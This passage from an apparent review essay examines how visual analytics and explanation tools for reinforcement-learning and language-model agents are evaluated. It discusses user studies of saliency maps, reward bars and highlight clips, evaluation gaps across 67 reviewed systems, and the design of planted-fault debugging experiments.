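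None of the six log viewers displays the agent's activations alongside its text. The vectors in AgentLens, the coding-agent system and InconLens come from separate text-embedding models. They show which messages or programs are similar as text, so identical sentences get the same vector even if the agent's internal computation differed.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) comes closer to a combined display. It plots one curve for the model's internal states and another for the written reasoning, both along a direction that separates faithful from unfaithful reasoning. Its example uses TruthfulQA questions rather than the log of an agent that uses tools. A log viewer could add a similar pair of curves to its timeline, but only if the developer has access to the model's activations, and many commercial models return only text.

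## Evidence that the systems help their users

When designers report that a visual analytics system works, they may mean that its users like it, that they find something with it, that what they find is true, or that they then predict or improve the model better than they could have without it. Each of these claims needs its own kind of study:

| Claim | Study that can support it | What the study leaves open |
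|---|---|---|
| Users like the system | Ratings and interviews | Whether they understood the model |
| They find something | Case study in which outsiders use the system on a real model | Whether the finding is true |
| The finding is true | Experiment on the model, or a model with properties that the researchers know beforehand | Whether a simpler tool would have revealed it too |
| They predict or improve the model better | Random assignment to the system or an alternative, scored by correct predictions or the resulting model | Whether the result holds for other people, models and tasks |

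Researchers sometimes support a claim with evidence for an easier one. In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), 32 participants read pairs of explanations for an agent's actions and chose the more helpful one in each pair. They preferred the language model's explanations to ones built from templates, and did not prefer explanations written by people. The researchers concluded that the language model's explanations were useful, but nobody had to use one to predict an action. (The ten students who all preferred PolicyExplainer didn't have to either.)

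There is also little evidence that the findings are true. Atrey and colleagues found additional experimental evidence for only three of 46 claims based on saliency maps. Six years later, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described such maps as mainly an exploratory tool for studying agents, and identified only two studies that moved towards systematic, quantitative analysis.

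### How designers evaluated 67 systems

Of the 67 systems that La Rosa and colleagues reviewed, 24 had no evaluation except usage scenarios, in which the designers demonstrate the system themselves. Susan, the fictional user of ActiVis, comes from such a scenario. A scenario explains how a system is meant to be used, but it can't show that anyone else would find the same thing, because the designers choose the example and already know where to click.

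Only five systems had a quantitative user study, and another 16 had user studies that reported only descriptive feedback. None of the five was in the "model behaviour" category, which includes systems that reconstruct an agent's policy.

Outsiders can't easily fill this gap, because only 23 systems came with public code. Two more offered just a demonstration, and 42 offered nothing beyond the paper. Three of the reviewers tried the available code and found four of the 23 systems hard to use because they were poorly documented.

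The systems were also published a median of four years after the type of model they explain, although the median was only two years for transformers. Engineers may have moved on to another type of model by then.

Ten systems were intended for end users, and none explained learned features or model behaviour. As a result, experiments with the general public mostly test single displays, such as a saliency map or a set of clips, rather than the large multi-view systems that experts use.

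These figures describe the field up to about 2022, and the companion website by La Rosa and colleagues lists the same 67 systems. Evaluations of newer systems for language-model agents are similarly uneven. AgentLens was evaluated in a controlled comparison, while AgentTrails had no user study.

### Saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), one of the most detailed controlled studies on agents, tested two displays separately and together. The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four quadrants of the map, each containing an object such as a fort or a tank. It gained points for damaging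 enemies and lost points when friendly units were damaged.

The agent had a separate network for each of six types of reward. The value of an action is the sum of their estimates:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over the reward types c

The interface could show these estimates as bars. Here is an invented example with two of the six types:

| Action | Damage to enemies | Damage to friends | Total |
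|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the tank | 60 | −10 | 50 |
| Attack the fort | 120 | −40 | 80 |

The agent attacks the fort because the larger gain outweighs the larger expected loss. The saliency maps showed how much each estimate changed when the program altered a property of an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy.

One group saw the reward bars, another saw the saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At each decision point, participants predicted which object the agent would attack. They then saw its action and any explanation, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions for four basic concepts and some finer points.

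People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, seeing reward bars was associated with better descriptions (p = 0.012). The evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

The predictions did not show a similar benefit. None of the groups improved over the session, and the results varied greatly with the situation:

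| Decision points | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of the control group predicted correctly |
| 6, 9 and 11 | The control group was the most accurate, and the group with both displays the least |
| 10 and 12 | No group exceeded 25%, the rate expected from guessing |

People who describe the agent better may therefore still be unable to predict what it will do. Participants earned part of the score by saying that the agent tries to maximise its points, and 36 of the 46 who said so had seen the reward bars. Those 36 could have learned this from the labels and totals without understanding how the agent would weigh a new choice. The p-values may also be somewhat too small, because the researchers assigned whole sessions to a treatment but analysed participants as if they were independent.

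In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants matched saliency maps to scenes from Pac-Man well above chance, but they predicted the agent's actions no better with the maps than with plain screenshots.

### The cost of two explanations

The group with both displays also had more work to do. At every decision point, they took longer than the control group's time plus the extra time each display added on its own. For example, if the control group took three minutes and either display alone raised this to four, people with both would take more than five. Each decision had a time limit (12 minutes for the first and eight for the rest), and the group with both displays ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined.

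Anderson and colleagues suggest that participants tried to account for all the information at once. At decision point 6, for example, someone with both displays weighed the agent's health, the difference between friends and enemies, and the enemies' health, and predicted wrongly. A control-group participant predicted correctly by simply picking the enemy with the lowest health.

More information doesn't always slow people down, but it can have other drawbacks. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which explains agents with altered game images, participants in every condition spent about the same time on the main tasks. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that people were least confident when a summary combined all types of highlight. Participants also underestimated the agents because many of the highlighted clips showed rare situations or moments of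 uncertainty.

### Selected clips with and without saliency

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether saliency maps are more useful when a program also chooses which moments to show. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One earned the normal game points, one earned points only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The researchers therefore knew broadly what each agent had learned to pursue.

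Researchers divided 133 online participants into four groups. Two groups saw clips sampled at random from normal play, and two saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. In each pair, one group also saw saliency maps, shown as green highlighting on the video.

The researchers changed HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to measure a state's importance as the difference between the value estimates of the best and second-best actions, rather than the best and worst. With estimates of 5.0, 4.9 and −4, the importance is 0.1 instead of 9. This suits an agent with nine possible actions, some of which it rarely tries and may therefore value wrongly.

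Participants first described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it. Selecting wrong objects lowered their score, so selecting everything was a poor approach. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose which should play on their behalf, earning ten cents for each correct answer.

| Display | Mean score for selecting objects | Correct choices of agent |
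|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random clips with saliency | 0.73 | 65% |
| High-stakes clips | 2.50 | 70% |
| High-stakes clips with saliency | 2.55 | 71% |

The high-stakes clips led to significantly better results on both tasks when shown without saliency maps. When the maps were added, the clips' advantage was significant for selecting objects but not for choosing agents. These results extend the original HIGHLIGHTS result to deep networks and show that the clips also help people identify what an agent is trying to do.

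Adding saliency maps did not significantly improve either score. With random clips, people selected objects less accurately when they had the maps. The reported one-sided test for improvement gave p = 0.965. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, so the maps may have misled people, but the evidence is inconclusive.

The written descriptions gave slightly stronger evidence that the maps helped. Among people who saw high-stakes clips, those with maps scored 2.13 and those without scored 1.50 (p = 0.088). The maps seem to have helped them notice that the agents relied mostly on the area around Pac-Man. Yet participants mentioned the highlighting in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers about strategy, and in even fewer of their reasons when comparing agents. A map on a moving video may be easy to ignore, so this study doesn't show how useful the same map would be to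 an analyst who could pause the video and test an idea. The 19 participants with advanced AI experience seemed to benefit more from the maps when choosing agents, but each group had only four or five of them.

When people are asked to choose the better agent, the correct answer also depends on what "better" means. Huber and colleagues used the game score. In *GANterfactual-RL*, which used similar agents, the agent that feared ghosts had the lowest average score, 944 points, but survived for about 6,490 steps, while the highest scorer survived for 708. If answers were judged by game score, someone who preferred the agent that survived longer would be marked wrong despite understanding its behaviour.

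### What observers infer from video

Researchers also need to know what people understand without a display in order to tell how much it adds. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of agents at successive stages of training, with no explanatory display. They first interviewed nine people, then gave a questionnaire to 34 others. The second group watched three videos of a cleaning robot navigating a room and three of a robot arm pushing a box of medicine across a table.

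Observers were fairly good at seeing that the robots were learning. They judged the cleaning robot to be learning faster early on and the arm to be learning faster later, which matched the robots' reward curves. The explanations in their 816 written responses fell into four themes: the robot's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned. Many responses described the robots in human terms, as if they deliberately explored, remembered mistakes or reasoned about the room. Only eight responses explicitly attributed a machine learning mechanism to the robot.

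Some of these inferences go beyond anything in the training. In the interviews, one observer thought that an agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. The questions may have encouraged such answers, because the interviewers asked what was going on in the agent's "brain" and the questionnaire included direct questions about goals and knowledge. Hilpert and colleagues didn't score whether each explanation was correct, so the study doesn't measure how often observers are wrong. But it suggests that people who watch an agent improve can form a plausible explanation of why it did, which is a reason to test explanations even when the reward curve and the video agree.

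### From better judgements to better agents

A more demanding measure is the quality of the agent that a person trains. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), participants trained agents by giving corrective feedback. The study compared demonstrations chosen to show salient contrasts with random demonstrations and a control condition. The final agents averaged 9.77 points with salient contrasts, 9.02 with random demonstrations (p = 0.037) and 8.11 in the control condition (p < 0.0001).

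Participants could also delegate the task to their agent. In the condition with salient contrasts, those who delegated had better agents than those who did not, while the other conditions showed no such difference. So participants in that condition seem to have relied on their agents more appropriately, not just trusted them more. This is good evidence for the whole procedure, but the researchers deliberately made bad actions easy to spot and correct. A fault that shows up only after hundreds of normal steps would be a harder test.

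The experiment on comparing groups of clips used a similar measure, the reward the trained agents earned, but ten participants were too few to establish a difference.

### Planting a known fault

The most direct test of whether a system helps with debugging is to plant a fault in some agents and see which analysts find it. The corridor robot that follows a fixed routine would be a suitable case. The researchers would first confirm the fault by running this robot and one without the fault in a longer corridor. They would then give analysts data only from the usual corridor, where both robots earn the same reward.

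The analysts should examine a mix of sound and faulty agents without knowing how many are faulty. One group would use only video and reward curves, and the other would also use the visual analytics system. Both groups should have equal time, and the researchers should record how long each judgement takes. The researchers should also ask the analysts what the fault is, because an analyst could flag the right agent for the wrong reason.

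False alarms matter as much as detections. Here is an invented result:

| Tools | Faulty agents flagged | Sound agents flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and reward curves | 60% | 20% | 1.09 |
| Video, reward curves and the new system | 80% | 60% | 0.59 |

If the researchers reported only detections, the new system would look better. The last column measures how well people distinguish faulty agents from sound ones:

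d′ = z(share of faulty agents flagged) − z(share of sound agents flagged)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. A d′ of 0 means that people flag sound and faulty agents equally often. In this example, the new system makes people more suspicious but worse at telling the agents apart.

Greydanus and colleagues showed participants videos of two of their Breakout agents playing, one that relied on added hint pixels and a control agent that did not. Participants watched the videos first without saliency maps, then with them.

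Without the maps, 67.7% of participants said that the faulty agent was using the ball, and with them the same percentage correctly identified the hint pixels. After seeing the maps, 58.1% chose the control agent as the one with the more robust strategy, 25.8% chose the faulty agent, and the rest chose neither. Participants generally wrote that they had switched to the control agent after noticing that the faulty one attended to the hint pixels.

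This is stronger evidence than a preference rating because the researchers knew the right answer. But every participant saw the maps second, so some of the improvement could have come from watching the videos again. The study also used only one pair of agents, which is too few to estimate a false alarm rate, and did not give participants reward curves. The result may not carry over from pixels in a fixed place to a fault in an agent's memory or in its estimates of distant rewards.

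Anderson and colleagues found a fault in their agent by accident. During training, the agent made random exploratory moves, some of which hit friendly units, and the algorithm included the effects of these moves in its value estimates. The random moves stopped after training, but the estimates still included the penalties. In the invented table of reward bars, the −40 for attacking the fort could be such an error. Only eight of the 124 participants pointed out this "paranoia", all of whom had seen reward bars. The bars evidently made the fault visible, but most people who saw them did not mention it. Since nobody had asked participants to look for faults, eight is probably a low estimate of how many could have found it.

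### Open-ended work and controlled tasks

Designers can argue that a questionnaire doesn't match how experts work. An engineer may spend weeks with a model, change the question several times and discover something that nobody could have thought to ask about. La Rosa and colleagues similarly write that the right evaluation method depends on the research question. They also say that existing evaluations follow good practice in visual analytics, although they recommend involving users more.

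The reply is partly right. The discovery that photographs of tench often show people's hands is valuable because nobody set out to look for hands. Asking participants to find hands would have revealed the answer. Short sessions also put complex systems at a disadvantage. The experts who tested VISITOR, for example, might have used its map more after a month. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified their game to isolate the effects of the displays, so their results may not hold for complex games.

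Findings from open-ended work should still be tested. An expert who suspects that a network relies on hands can test this on the network itself, without recruiting participants. Open-ended work also doesn't justify evaluating a system only through usage scenarios, because there the designers demonstrate the system, rather than independent experts exploring it.

A planted-fault test can also be open-ended. Researchers can give analysts a set of agents and ask which they would refuse to deploy, and why. If an analyst reports a problem that nobody planted, the researchers can check whether it is real before counting it as a false alarm.

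The shortage of experts is a more serious obstacle. If each person judges one faulty agent, a study needs about 80 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share who find the fault. Few designers can recruit 160 reinforcement learning engineers. They could instead ask eight experts to examine 12 agents each, six with the system and six without, in varying order. That gives 96 judgements and allows each expert's results with and without the system to be compared. Judgements by the same person are not independent, so the study might still miss a modest benefit, and eight experts can't represent the whole profession. The experts should also practise with the system for several days first, or the test will mostly measure how quickly they can learn it.
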